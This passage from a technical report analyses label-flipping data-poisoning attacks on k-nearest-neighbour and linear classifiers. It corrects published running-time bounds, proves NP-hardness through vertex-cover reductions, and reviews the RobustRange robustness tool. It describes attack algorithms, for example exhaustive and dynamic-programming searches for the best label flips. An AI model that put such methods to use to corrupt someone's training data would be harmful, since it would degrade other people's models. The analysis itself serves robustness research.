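Test points that lie close together tend to become boundary points together, so the result of a single run can be far below the average. Suppose the nine points are the training set and 400 of 1,000 test points lie very close to 11. With a cut every 6.5 units, a cut falls between 10 and 12 with probability 2/6.5, or about 31 per cent, and all 400 then drop out of the count. The chance that this happens in all five independent draws is about 0.3 per cent, so an attacker who keeps the best of five poisons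 is unlikely to lose those points.

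## How fast the k-NN scheme runs, and what limits any scheme

A cell with s points has 2^s possible sets of flipped labels, so the largest cell decides how long the k-NN scheme's exhaustive search takes. Ihara Centurion and colleagues give the total running time as

n·2^(2^O(d + k/ε)),

where O hides a constant factor. Doubling the data only doubles this time, but d, k and 1/ε sit in an exponent of an exponent.

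### A correction to the published time

The limit on the number of points in a cell was k·(4h + 1)^d, with h = (2kβ/ε)·2^(8k/ε). Its logarithm to base 2 is about

8dk/ε + d·log(8kβ/ε) + log k.

Since β grows in proportion to √d, the middle term contributes d log d. Everything else is at most of the order of dk/ε, so the search time is

n·2^(2^O(dk/ε + d log d)).

The inner exponent contains the product of d and k/ε, where the published formula has their sum. Ihara Centurion and colleagues' printed bound on the cell size also has a product, (d + O(1))·8k/ε, which becomes a sum only in the last step. When they simplify the same expression, they also leave out a power of √d and so lose the d log d term. If d and k/ε are both 30, the sum is 60 and the product is 900. Doubling both doubles the sum but quadruples the product, so no constant factor can make up the difference. For a fixed d, the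 two formulas agree.

For fixed d, k and ε, the total running time is not linear in n, because the steps outside the search eventually take longer than the search as n grows. Drawing the partition takes polynomial time, and dividing the budget among the cells takes about nm steps, since a cell cannot use more flips than it has points. The scheme still has the running time of an EPTAS.

### A million points in one cell

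The limit of about 10¹⁵⁰ points per cell for d = 2, k = 3 and ε = 0.1 comes mostly from the factor 2^(8dk/ε), which is 2⁴⁸⁰. Even on a line (d = 1) with ε = 0.5, the same factor is 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. These are upper limits, and a cell could be much smaller, but the following example, which is not from a published paper, suggests that this is unusual.

In a 1,000 by 1,000 square lattice of points, with neighbouring points one unit apart, γ is 1 everywhere if k = 3 and each point counts as its own neighbour. With square cells, β = 2, B = 120 and C = 2¹²⁰, which is about 10³⁶. Every point has the target size 120 and gets level 1 or 2, depending on the random offset, so the cells are at least 10³⁶ units across. The data set is only 1,413 units across, and the chance that any cut passes through it is about 2 × 10⁻³³. The attacker therefore almost certainly has to search all 2^1,000,000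 sets of labels. Measuring distances in another unit changes the levels, but the cells are smaller than the data in at most 3 per cent of draws.

Part of the problem is that C is larger than it needs to be. The published analysis adds up the chance of a level change over k neighbours. The corrected analysis of boundary points counts that chance once, using the factor F by which γ can drop between a point and its neighbours. If the attacker knows F, log C = 2·log(2F)/ε is enough, and this part of the exponent no longer depends on k. On the lattice F is 1, so 2⁴⁸⁰ shrinks to 2⁸⁰, which is still far more than a million.

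A plain grid is much better here. In a block of 40 by 40 lattice points, only the 156 points along the edge, just under 10 per cent, can have a neighbour outside the block. But the block has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible labellings. With 7 by 7 blocks, up to 49 per cent of the points are boundary points, and searching all the blocks exhaustively at a billion labellings per second would still take more than 300 years. A usable attack therefore needs a faster method than exhaustive search as well as smaller cells.

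Ihara Centurion and colleagues report no experiments. They also don't prove that their problem is NP-hard, and no later publication seems to do so. The closest published result is in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), which proves hardness for an attacker who inserts a single training point, even when k is 1. That result doesn't carry over to label flips, since sorting finds the best flips when k is 1.

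### Vertex cover as a label-flipping problem

For k = 3 and a separate test set, the attack is NP-hard. The reduction below starts from vertex cover and does not come from a published paper.

Given a graph, use one axis of space for each vertex and one more for each edge. The data consist of

- a training point with label 1 for each vertex v, at distance 1 from the origin along the axis of v;
- a test point with label 1 for each edge uv, halfway between the training points of u and v;
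- a training point with label 2 for each edge, at distance 0.5 from the test point along the edge's own axis. We call it the opposing point.

The training points closest to the test point for uv are its opposing point, at distance 0.5, and the points for u and v, at about 0.71. The next closest is at least 0.86 away. The three closest points vote 2 to 1 for label 1, which is correct. Flipping the label of u, v or both makes the prediction wrong. Flipping the opposing point's label never helps the attacker, because the prediction is then wrong only if both u and v are flipped.

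OPT is therefore the largest number of edges that m vertices can touch. For a triangle, OPT is 2 with one flip and 3 with two. Some m-poison corrupts every test point exactly when the graph has a vertex cover with m vertices, so an attacker who could always find the best flips quickly could also solve vertex cover quickly.

The same data also limit approximation. Suppose a scheme guarantees a corruption of at least OPT − εE, where E is the number of edges and so of test points. Let τ be the size of the smallest vertex cover. Run the scheme with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop when the flipped vertices leave at most εE edges untouched. This happens by the time the budget reaches τ, because OPT is then E. Adding one end of each untouched edge gives a cover with at most τ + εE vertices. In a *cubic* graph, where every vertex has three edges, τ vertices can touch at most 3τ edges, so E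 ≤ 3τ and

size of the cover ≤ (1 + 3ε)·τ.

With a small ε, the attack would thus find vertex covers of nearly minimum size in cubic graphs. *Pair-Merge Tokenisation Is Hard to Approximate on Binary Strings and Strongly NP-Hard* (2026) restates the known result that, for some constant ε₀ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish cubic graphs that have a cover of size κ from those in which every cover has at least (1 + ε₀)κ vertices. If 3ε is less than ε₀, the scheme could distinguish them. So unless P = NP, no additive scheme can run in time polynomial in n and d for every fixed ε. The same is true of multiplicative schemes, because their guarantee is at least as strong.

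The constant ε₀ has no stated value, but a related result gives a numerical limit on ε. According to *Approximating Subdense Instances of Covering Problems* (2010), Berman and Karpinski proved that it is NP-hard to approximate vertex cover within any factor below 55/54 in graphs with at most four edges at each vertex. The attack gives a factor of 1 + 4ε for these graphs, so it is also NP-hard for any ε below 1/216, or about 0.46 per cent. An attacker who accepts a loss of 5 per cent may still have a fast algorithm. For larger losses, one option is the greedy attack, which reaches at least 63 per cent of OPT on these data because the number of edges touched has diminishing returns.

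### Three dimensions are enough for a separate test set

A graph with 1,000 vertices and 1,500 edges needs 2,500 dimensions in this construction. The published scheme's running time is doubly exponential in the dimension d, so this construction creates no conflict. The same graph also fits into three dimensions, however, and in that case there is a conflict. This derivation also does not come from a published paper.

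Place the vertices at different points of the curve (x, x², x³), with x between 0 and 0.1. For two vertices at x = s and x = t, there is a sphere that touches the curve at both and leaves the rest of the curve outside. Write a = s + t and b = st. The centre of the sphere is at

( ab(1 + 3a² − 3b), ½(1 − a² − 2b − 3a⁴ + 3b²), a(1 + 2a² − 3b) ).

Multiplying out shows that the squared distance from this centre to the curve at x exceeds the squared distance to the two vertices by

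(x − s)²·(x − t)²·[(x + s + t)² + 1 + 2(s² + st + t²)].

The expression in square brackets is always positive, so the difference is zero only at the two vertices. Whichever two we choose, they are closer to the centre than any other vertex.

The construction now places a test point with label 1 at the centre for each edge of the graph, and one training point with label 2 at (0, ½, 0). All the centres lie within 0.22 of this opposing point and more than 0.45 from the curve. So each test point's three nearest training points are the opposing point and the two ends of its edge. The votes are the same as before, but all edges now share one opposing point. The coordinates are fractions of moderate length, so a computer can write them down in polynomial time.

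For a separate test set, Ihara Centurion and colleagues combine their additive guarantee with a running time of (n_train + n_test)·2^(2^O(d + k/ε)), which is linear in the number of points when d = 3, k = 3 and ε is fixed. Applied to the points on the curve, their theorem would give a fast randomised approximation of vertex cover in cubic graphs to any accuracy. The theorem therefore cannot hold for all data unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. The corrected running time does not avoid this problem, because it is still polynomial for fixed d, k and ε.

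The theorem fails here because of the density condition. Each test point is about half a unit from its third neighbour, while the vertices are crowded onto a short piece of curve. Their γ shrinks as the number of vertices grows, so F has no fixed limit. The corrected proof still applies when F has a fixed limit.

### When the training points are the targets

The main theorem of Ihara Centurion and colleagues measures corruption on the training points themselves. This case is also hard to approximate, but the proof needs more dimensions. The version below, again not from a published paper, uses k = 5 and counts each point as its own neighbour.

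As before, each vertex has its own axis and a point with label 1 at distance 1 along it. Each edge uv now has c *edge points* with label 1 instead of one test point. Each edge point lies one unit from the midpoint of u and v, along its own axis. It has two opposing points with label 2, each one unit away from it along a separate new axis. Each vertex point and each opposing point also has four companions with the same label, farther out on the same axis at 1.50, 1.51, 1.52 and 1.53 units.

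An edge point's squared distance is 1 to its opposing points, 1.5 to u and v, and at least 2 to all other points. With its own vote, label 1 wins by 3 to 2, and flipping u or v reverses the result. The vertex points and opposing points have only their companions as neighbours, so they start with unanimous votes. Flipping m vertices corrupts all c edge points of every edge that those vertices touch. Apart from this, no flip can corrupt more than six points: five in a group of companions and one edge point. The corruption of any m-poison is thus at most

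c·(number of edges touched by flipped vertices) + 6m.

For a large constant c, the second term is negligible. In a cubic graph, n is at most 15cE, and the same steps as before give a vertex cover with at most (1 + 45ε + 12/c)·τ vertices. With a large enough c and a small enough ε, this would approximate vertex cover to any accuracy. So unless P = NP, no scheme can run in time polynomial in n and d here either.

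This construction also shows how strongly the running time must depend on d. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection of n points to a number of dimensions proportional to log n changes no squared distance between them by more than 10 per cent. Such changes are too small to close the gap between 1.5 and 2 or the gaps around the companions. The attack is therefore hard to approximate even when d is only a constant times log n. A scheme whose running time grew like 2^d would take polynomial time on these data, so no such scheme exists for small ε unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

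A stronger assumption gives a stronger limit. The *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) says that the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true, takes exponential time. *Minimum Fill-In* (2016) uses a consequence of it for graphs with a bounded number of edges at each vertex. For some fixed accuracy, no algorithm approximates vertex cover on n vertices in time 2^O(n^(1−δ)), however small the constant δ > 0 is. Here n grows exponentially with d, so the time for a small fixed ε has to be doubly exponential in d. (Because the projection is random, the argument needs the version of ETH that covers randomised algorithms.)

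### Smaller cells from separating spheres

By contrast, the running time need not be doubly exponential in 1/ε when d is fixed and the targets are the training points. The improvement comes from a theorem that Miller, Teng, Thurston and Vavasis published in 1997. *Separators for intersection graphs of spheres* (Fox and Tidor, 2026) restates and strengthens the theorem, and *A Simple Proof of the Existence of a Planar Separator* gives a short proof with explicit constants. The application to label flips below is not from a published paper.

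Each data point p has a ball around it whose radius γ(p) is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A sphere that doesn't cut this ball leaves p and its k nearest neighbours on the same side. If we divide the data with spheres, a point can therefore become a boundary point only if a sphere cuts its ball.

The theorem limits the number of cut balls. Let κ be the largest number of balls that share any location, and let λ again be the doubling constant, which is 7 in the plane. For n balls, there is a sphere that

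- cuts at most 4κ^(1/d)·n^(1−1/d) of them, and
- has at most a fraction λ/(λ + 1) of their centres on either side.

To find it, take the smallest ball that contains a fraction 1/(λ + 1) of the centres, and call its radius 1. Then draw a sphere around the same centre with a random radius between 1 and 2. The region inside the sphere contains the first ball and fits into λ balls of radius 1, each with at most a fraction 1/(λ + 1) of the centres, so each side of the sphere has at most a fraction λ/(λ + 1) of them. The sphere cuts a ball of radius ρ with probability at most 2ρ. Large balls are more likely to be cut, but at most κ balls can overlap at any point, so only a few large ones fit. Adding up the probabilities gives the bound.

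For the k-NN balls, κ is at most k times a constant that depends on d. The sector argument from the previous section gives κ ≤ 13 for k = 3 in the plane.

Now cut the data repeatedly, dividing every piece that has more than M points. A piece with x points adds at most 4x·(κ/x)^(1/d) boundary points, which is a smaller share of x when x is large. To add up the losses, group the pieces by size, so that the largest in a group is at most (λ + 1)/λ times the smallest. A piece and a part of it can't belong to the same group, so the pieces in each group are disjoint and contain at most n points altogether. The shares form a geometric series, and the total is

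number of boundary points ≤ A·n·(κ/M)^(1/d), where A = 4/(1 − (λ/(λ + 1))^(1/d)).

This is at most εn if

M = κ·(A/ε)^d.

For a fixed dimension, the cells therefore need only O(k/ε^d) points, and exhaustive search takes n·2^O(k/ε^d) steps. The exponent now grows polynomially in 1/ε instead of exponentially. In the plane, halving ε multiplies the number of points per cell by four, whereas in the published scheme it squares the factor 2⁴⁸⁰.

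Finding the spheres takes polynomial time for fixed d, and Fox and Tidor describe efficient randomised algorithms for it. This gives an additive scheme with the running time of an EPTAS for any set of distinct points, however sharply the density changes. The loss is also at most εn in every run, not only on average.

The constants are still large. In the plane, A is about 62, so cells can hold up to five million points when k = 3 and ε = 0.1. That is far fewer than 10¹⁵⁰ but still far too many to search. Much smaller cells may be enough for real data, as they are for the lattice, where each block has 1,600 points.

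A second use of the spheres avoids exhaustive search inside the cells. Find a sphere that cuts few balls in a cell, and try every combination of flips among the neighbours of the points whose balls it cuts. Once those labels are fixed, no remaining point depends on labels from both sides. The attacker can then solve the two sides separately for every budget, by the same method, and combine the results. For a cell with M points, the number of combinations is

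2^O(k·κ^(1/d)·M^(1−1/d)).

With M = κ(A/ε)^d and d fixed, the exponent is proportional to k²/ε^(d−1). In the plane, with k fixed, the running time therefore grows like 2^O(1/ε), compared with 2^O(1/ε²) for exhaustive search.

The new scheme has no multiplicative guarantee because the theorem limits how many balls a sphere cuts, but not the chance that it cuts any particular one. If the budget is small, every point that an optimal poison corrupts could be a boundary point. The thin sets from the previous section avoid this problem, though their pieces may be much larger.

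For a separate test set, the balls are centered on the test points. Any number of these balls can overlap, so κ can be as large as n_test. It reaches n_test in the three-dimensional construction, because every test point's ball contains the opposing point at (0, ½, 0). When κ is small, the method works as before, except that M now limits the number of test points in a cell, and these test points depend on at most kM training labels.

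### What remains unproved in fixed dimension

When the points lie on a line, a simple dynamic program solves the problem exactly for every fixed k, whether or not the test set is separate. The k nearest neighbours of any point are k consecutive training points, so an attacker can go through the training points from left to right, remembering only which of the last k labels were flipped and how many flips are left. This takes about 2^k·nm steps, plus the time to count votes. The method is not taken from a published paper.

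In the plane, a separate test set already makes the exact attack NP-hard for k = 3. This report derives that from the standard result that vertex cover is NP-hard even for planar graphs with at most three edges at each vertex. Draw such a graph with horizontal and vertical lines, and place training points with label 1 about one unit apart along every edge, including one at each corner. Halfway between successive points, put a test point with label 1 and, 0.1 units from it, a training point with label 2. An edge that receives an even number of extra points, say 2j, raises the size of the smallest cover by exactly j. If the number is odd, spacing the points slightly closer on one stretch makes it even. The best attack therefore gives the smallest cover of the original graph. Unless P = NP, this rules out an FPTAS, additive or multiplicative, but not a slower scheme. The curve construction needs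 the third dimension, so whether a PTAS exists for every separate test set in the plane remains open.

When the targets are the training points, there is no hardness proof for k ≥ 3 in any fixed dimension. The construction with companions needs many edge points around each vertex, and in a fixed dimension only a limited number of points can share a neighbour. So there may still be a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best flips exactly, or an FPTAS. The best exact method that follows from the arguments here applies the sphere recursion to the whole data set. In the plane, with k fixed, it takes 2^O(√n) steps, which is far fewer than 2ⁿ but more than any polynomial.

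## Label flips against linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the *bias*, and predicts +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Its boundary is a line in the plane and a flat surface in higher dimensions. A single label flip can move the whole boundary, so dividing the data into cells, as for k-NN, does not isolate the flip's effects.

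### Robustness without a model of the learner

Gupta and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim will use a linear classifier but not how the victim will train it. The attacker wants one target point to receive a particular label. The robustness r is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the desired label.

This definition removes the two-level structure of most attacks on trained classifiers. The attacker can take any linear classifier that gives the target the desired label and flip the labels of exactly the training points that classifier gets wrong. So r is the smallest number of training errors among all such classifiers.

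An attack on a particular learner may take more than r flips, because several classifiers can fit the poisoned labels and the learner may return one that leaves the target's label unchanged. It may also take fewer, because r includes flips that correct errors the learner would allow. Suppose points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have labels +1, −1 and +1, and the attacker wants +1 for a target at 3. No linear classifier fits these labels, so r is 1. But a learner that allows one training error may predict +1 everywhere without any flips.

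### The reduction from vertex cover

Gupta and colleagues state that finding r is NP-hard and sketch a reduction from vertex cover. They use one feature for each vertex of the graph and one extra feature. Each vertex becomes a training point with label −1 that has a 1 in its own feature and 0 elsewhere. Each edge becomes a training point with label +1 that has a 1 in the features of both its ends and in the extra feature. The target has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as −1.

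For a triangle, this gives six training points with four features. Weights of −1 for the vertices and 3 for the extra feature, with no bias, fit all six labels but give the target +1. If the attacker flips the labels of two vertices, which together cover all three edges, then weights of 3 for these two and −1 for both the third vertex and the extra feature fit the new labels and give the target −1. The construction is meant to make r equal 2, the size of the triangle's smallest cover.

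However, the definition allows a bias, and the sketch overlooks what a negative bias can do. With all four weights equal to 1 and a bias of −2, a linear classifier achieves the attacker's goal with no flips:

| Point | Desired label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each vertex | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Each edge | +1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Target | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The same classifier works for every graph, so r is always 0 and the reduction as printed has no connection with vertex cover. The error is in the step that infers a negative weight for each vertex whose label is −1, because the label implies only that the weight plus the bias is negative.

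Two small changes repair the proof. Neither comes from a published paper. One is to allow only classifiers without a bias. The other is to keep the bias and add |V| + 1 copies of the origin, the point whose features are all 0, with label +1. The origin's score is the bias alone. A negative bias therefore gets all the copies wrong, which costs more flips than covering the graph with all its vertices. (If the data may not contain duplicates, |V| + 1 pairs of opposite points p and −p on an additional axis have the same effect, because a negative bias gets at least one point in each pair wrong.)

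The proof for the version with copies is as follows.

1. Suppose the graph has a cover of s vertices. Flip their labels. Give the cover vertices weight 3, the other vertices −1 and the extra feature −1, and use a bias of 0.5. Each edge has at least one end in the cover, so its score is at least 3 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The target's score is −0.5, and all other labels fit too. So r is at most s.
2. Now take any set of flips and a classifier that fits the result. If the bias is negative, the attacker has flipped more than |V| labels, and the set of all vertices is a smaller cover.
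3. If the bias is at least 0, consider an edge uv whose label the attacker left at +1. The target's score, which is the weight of the extra feature plus the bias, is negative. The edge's score is not, so the weights of u and v must have a positive sum. At least one of them is positive, say that of u. With a non-negative bias, the point for u then gets +1, so the attacker must have flipped it.
4. For each edge whose own label the attacker flipped, choose one of its ends. Together with the flipped vertices, these ends form a cover that is no larger than the number of flips.

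So r equals the size of the smallest vertex cover. The proof also shows how to convert any set of flips, in polynomial time, into a cover of at most the same size. An algorithm that always came within a factor c of r would therefore come within a factor c of the smallest vertex cover.

### How closely anyone can approximate r

A simple algorithm finds a cover at most twice the minimum size. It repeatedly picks an edge that is not yet covered and adds both ends. The edges it picks share no vertices, so any cover needs at least one vertex for each of them. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) reports that 2 is still the best factor known for a polynomial-time algorithm. The
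 largest factor proved NP-hard to achieve is √2 − δ, or just under 1.414, for any constant δ > 0, according to the same paper. This hardness result follows from a theorem on "2-to-2 games", whose proof Khot, Minzer and Safra completed in 2018, according to *Small-Set Expansion in Shortcode Graph and the 2-to-2 Conjecture* (2018).

If the *Unique Games Conjecture* is true, approximating vertex cover within any constant factor below 2 is NP-hard, which closes the gap between √2 and 2. Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable in a constraint determines the value of the other. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies nearly all constraints from systems in which every assignment satisfies only a tiny fraction.

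*What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of mathematics that OpenAI's AI systems produced, lists a 475-file proof of the conjecture, written for the proof checker Lean. If the proof is correct, the limit of 2 requires only that P and NP differ. But Fei and colleagues, writing in the same month, still treat the conjecture as open. The limit of √2 does not depend on the conjecture.

Both limits apply to r through the repaired reduction. A PTAS would approximate r to within 1 per cent in polynomial time, so none exists unless P = NP. *Cluster Deletion is as Hard to Approximate as Vertex Cover* (2026) obtains the same two limits in the same way for the problem of deleting as few edges as possible from a graph so that only separate, fully connected groups remain.

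The reduction also works when each edge joins k vertices instead of two and a cover must include at least one of them. This extension, which is not taken from a published paper, gives a much stronger limit. The training point for an edge has a 1 in k vertex features and in the extra feature. In step 1 of the proof, the cover vertices get weight k + 1 instead of 3. In step 3, k weights have a positive sum, so at least one is positive. The robustness r therefore equals the size of the smallest cover of this *hypergraph*.

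Covers of hypergraphs are harder to approximate. Karthik C.S. and Minzer (2026), in *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover*, prove that for every k of at least 4, approximating within any constant factor below k is NP-hard. Their theorem does not rely on the Unique Games Conjecture, and a 2005 result had already shown the same for factors below k − 1. Since k can be arbitrarily large, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates r within any constant factor. Under the same assumption, even an attacker willing to use a hundred times as many flips as necessary has no polynomial-time algorithm guaranteed to succeed.

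The budget form is just as hard. With one target, OPT is either 0 or 1. A scheme with any ε below 1, additive or multiplicative, would have to find a successful attack whenever one exists, so it would decide whether r is at most m. A test set of many identical copies of the target doesn't help, because all the copies get the same label.

### Additive loss and noisy data

In an additive version of the fewest-flips form, the attacker may use up to r + εn flips. The hardness of vertex cover in cubic graphs rules this out for small ε, as it did for k-NN. A cubic graph has 3|V|/2 edges, and *Pair-Merge Tokenisation Is Hard to Approximate on Binary Strings* points out that every cover has at least |V|/2 vertices. The repaired reduction uses 3.5|V| + 1 training points, which is at most 7r + 1. An additive loss of εn is therefore at most about 7εr, so an additive scheme would approximate vertex cover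 in cubic graphs to any accuracy. This argument does not give a numerical value for the smallest ε an attacker could hope for.

Work on learning from noisy data gives a hardness result. In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010) consider *monomials*, rules that predict +1 exactly when certain features are 1 and certain others are 0. Every monomial is a linear classifier. They prove that, for any constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that gets more than a fraction 1/2 + δ of the labels right, even if some monomial gets 1 − δ of them right. Always predicting the more common label already gets at least half right.

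Their proof encodes a constraint problem in the data so that the positive and negative examples have the same averages and the same two-, three- and four-way correlations. A classifier with many small weights and no dominant ones adds up many small contributions. The distribution of such a sum depends almost entirely on these statistics, so the classifier can hardly do better than guess. A classifier with a few dominant weights can do better, but those weights then reveal a good solution to the constraint problem.

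Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman and colleagues, had earlier proved the same limit for data that a general linear classifier labels almost perfectly. Before that, the strongest known result ruled out only approximating the highest possible number of correct labels within a factor of 84/85.

This applies to r if the target has its own feature, which is 0 for every training point. The feature's weight can give the target any label without affecting other predictions, so r is the smallest number of training errors that any linear classifier makes. With δ = 0.01, it is NP-hard to distinguish data where r is at most 1 per cent of the labels from data where it is at least 49 per cent. Unless P = NP, an additive scheme is therefore impossible for every fixed ε below 1/2. The construction also confirms that finding r exactly is NP-hard for linear classifiers with a bias, because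 Feldman and colleagues report that finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors has long been known to be NP-hard.

The limit of 1/2 is the best possible, because an attacker can always quickly find an attack that exceeds r by at most n/2, as long as the target doesn't coincide with a training point. The attacker chooses a boundary that passes through the target and no training point. If it gets more than half of the training labels wrong, the attacker swaps its two sides, so that it gets fewer than half wrong. The attacker then moves the boundary very slightly to put the target on the desired side. This requires flipping at most n/2 labels, so r is never more than n/2.

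One could reasonably object that these data hardly describe an attack, because the target's label requires no flips and all the flips repair existing noise. The following variant, which is not from a published paper, starts from training data that a linear classifier fits perfectly.

The construction adds two features to every point in the hard data, one equal to the point's label and one always equal to 1. It also adds copies of the origin with label +1, slightly more than half as many as there are original points. A classifier with weight 1 on the label feature, 0 on the others, and a bias of 0.5 fits all of this data. The target has a 1 in the label feature and 0 elsewhere, and the attacker wants it classified as −1. This requires either a negative bias, which misclassifies every copy of the origin, or a negative weight on the label feature. With a negative weight, the label feature counts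 against every correct label, so the classifier fits only the original points that the other features classify correctly without its help. Again, r equals the smallest number of errors on the hard data.

The copies increase the number of training points by half, so r is either close to 0 or close to a third of all labels. This rules out an additive scheme for every fixed ε below 1/3, even when the clean data contain no noise. Without a bias term, the copies are unnecessary and the limit on ε is again 1/2.

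### Few features or a wide margin

All these constructions need the number of features d to grow with the data. If d is fixed, one can find r exactly in polynomial time by listing every labelling that a linear classifier can produce.

Start with the target and its desired label, and add the training points one at a time. For each labelling in the list so far, try both labels for the new point and keep those that some linear classifier fits, which linear programming can check quickly. The list stays fairly short. Both labels are possible only if a boundary that produces the old labelling can pass exactly through the new point. This requirement removes one degree of freedom, so if L(n, d) is the largest possible length of the list,

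L(n + 1, d) ≤ L(n, d) + L(n, d − 1).

L(n, d) is at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points from n. This follows from the rule that generates Pascal's triangle. For fixed d, the bound grows like nᵈ. The labelling in the final list that differs least from the original labels gives r.

For 1,000 points in the plane, the list has at most 500,501 labellings, compared with about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of flips. The method also works for many test points at once, if they are added to the list and the attacker may choose any classifier that fits the poisoned labels. So linear classifiers in the plane are easier to attack than k-NN with a separate test set. But with ten features, the limit for 1,000 points rises to about 2.7 × 10²³ labellings.

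Requiring a *margin* also makes the problem easier, and the number of features then doesn't matter. Ben-David and Simon proved a result of this kind. The derivation below uses the *perceptron*, a simple training method. We add a constant feature to each point for the bias, and scale the data so that every point lies within 1 unit of the origin. A classifier whose weight vector has length 1 fits a point with margin γ if the point's score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least γ. Let r_γ be the smallest number of flips after which some classifier fits all the labels and the target's desired label with margin γ.

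The perceptron starts with all weights at 0. Whenever it gets a point x with label y wrong, it adds yx to the weights. Suppose that a classifier with weights w* of length 1 fits all the points with margin γ. Each mistake raises w·w* by at least γ and the squared length of w by at most 1. After T mistakes,

γT ≤ w·w* ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ √T,

so T is at most 1/γ². After that, the perceptron makes no more mistakes.

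The best attack with margin γ leaves some labels unflipped. The attacker doesn't know which ones, but a perceptron run on those points and the target would fit them all after at most 1/γ² mistakes, and its final weights would be the sum of yx over those mistakes. The attacker can therefore try every way of choosing up to 1/γ² points, with repetition, add up their yx and count the errors of the resulting classifier. Among the classifiers that give the target the desired label, the one with the fewest errors makes at most r_γ errors.

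For a fixed γ, the number of choices is polynomial in n. With 1,000 training points, it is about 42 billion for γ = 0.5 and about 10¹⁴⁴ for γ = 0.1. The method relaxes the target instead of the corruption. It never uses more flips than the best attack with margin γ, but that attack's number of flips, r_γ, may be far greater than r. The polynomial bound for fixed γ doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the margin in the vertex-cover data shrinks as the graph grows.

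### Lower and upper bounds in practice

Gupta and colleagues use data sets with between 16 and 784 features. Even with 16 features and 1,335 training points, the upper limit on the list's length is more than 10³⁶ labellings. Their program, RobustRange, computes a lower and an upper bound on r instead.

The lower bound comes from an integer program, which has one variable δᵢ for each training label, equal to 1 if the attacker flips that label and 0 otherwise:

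minimise δ₁ + … + δₙ, subject to y_t(w·x_t + b) ≥ c and yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + Mδᵢ ≥ c for every i.

Here x_t is the target, y_t is its desired label, c is a tiny positive number and M is a large one (1,000 in the paper). If δᵢ is 0, the classifier must fit the original label yᵢ. If δᵢ is 1, the large term Mδᵢ removes this requirement, and a further constraint makes the classifier fit the flipped label. A solver can find the exact r this way, but only for small data sets.

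RobustRange therefore divides the training data at random into parts, solves the program for each part and adds up the results. The sum can't exceed r, because a classifier that achieves r on the whole data set also gives the target its desired label, and so makes at least as many errors on each part as that part's optimum. The sum can be far below r, however, because the optimal classifier may differ between parts.

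With many features, the sum is often 0, for a geometric reason that Gupta and colleagues don't discuss. If a part has at most d points, and these and the target are in general position, a linear classifier can produce any labelling of them, so the part needs no flips. The film-review data have 6,920 training points and, in one version, 768 features. Dividing the points into 20 parts, the smallest number Gupta and colleagues mention, leaves only 346 in each, and the average lower bound is 0. One set of 11,678 text messages with 768 features has an average lower bound of 560. With 20 or more parts, this is possible only if many points coincide or are otherwise in special position.

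For the upper bound, RobustRange adds n + 1 copies of the target with the desired label to the training data and trains an ordinary linear classifier. If the classifier gives the target that label, the number of original training labels it gets wrong is an upper bound on r. Getting the target wrong would add n + 1 errors, more than getting all n original training points wrong, so a learner that minimised the number of errors would find r exactly. Practical learners minimise a smoother loss and may make more errors than necessary. RobustRange trains ten classifiers and keeps the smallest count.

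Gupta and colleagues tested the program on 15 data sets. The following table gives averages over the test points for six of them. The last column is the share of test points that got the desired label after retraining with the flips that gave the upper bound.

| Data set | Features | Training points | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
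| Letters | 16 | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| Loans | 18 | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 41 | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 6,920 | 0 | 1,142 | 97% |
| Essays | 768 | 11,678 | 0 | 351 | 22% |

Each upper bound took less than two minutes per test point, and each lower bound took less than four. The bounds are far apart on most data sets, but a lower bound can still be useful for an individual prediction. On the census data, the median lower bound was 0, but RobustRange proved that r is more than 500 for 5 per cent of the test points.

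The success rates show how r differs from an attack on a real learner. After about 11 flips in the digit data, some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the target the desired label, but the retrained classifier gave the desired label to only 17 per cent of the targets. On the census data, flipping two or four times as many labels, with the additional ones chosen at random, sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy but didn't make the attack more likely to succeed.

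The opposite discrepancy appears in a comparison with IP-relabel, a 2023 method that uses knowledge of the victim's model and loss function. On the film reviews with word-count features, RobustRange used 1,758 flips on average, about 26 times as many as IP-relabel's 67, and succeeded in 99 per cent of cases compared with 61 per cent. A large part of the 1,758 is probably due to labels that a linear classifier gets wrong anyway, which count towards r but which an attacker does not need to flip.

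IP-relabel found an attack for every test point on only two of the 15 data sets. Where it failed, Gupta and colleagues used the size of the whole training set as its bound, and by this measure RobustRange had the lower average on eight data sets. Half that size would have been a fairer substitute, since r is never more than n/2. Recalculating the printed averages with this substitute gives RobustRange the lower average on at most six data sets.

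They also tried the defence by Paudice and colleagues that corrects labels using each point's nearest neighbours. It raised the average robustness on only two of the 15 data sets and lowered it on the others.

### Exact attacks on a fixed training run

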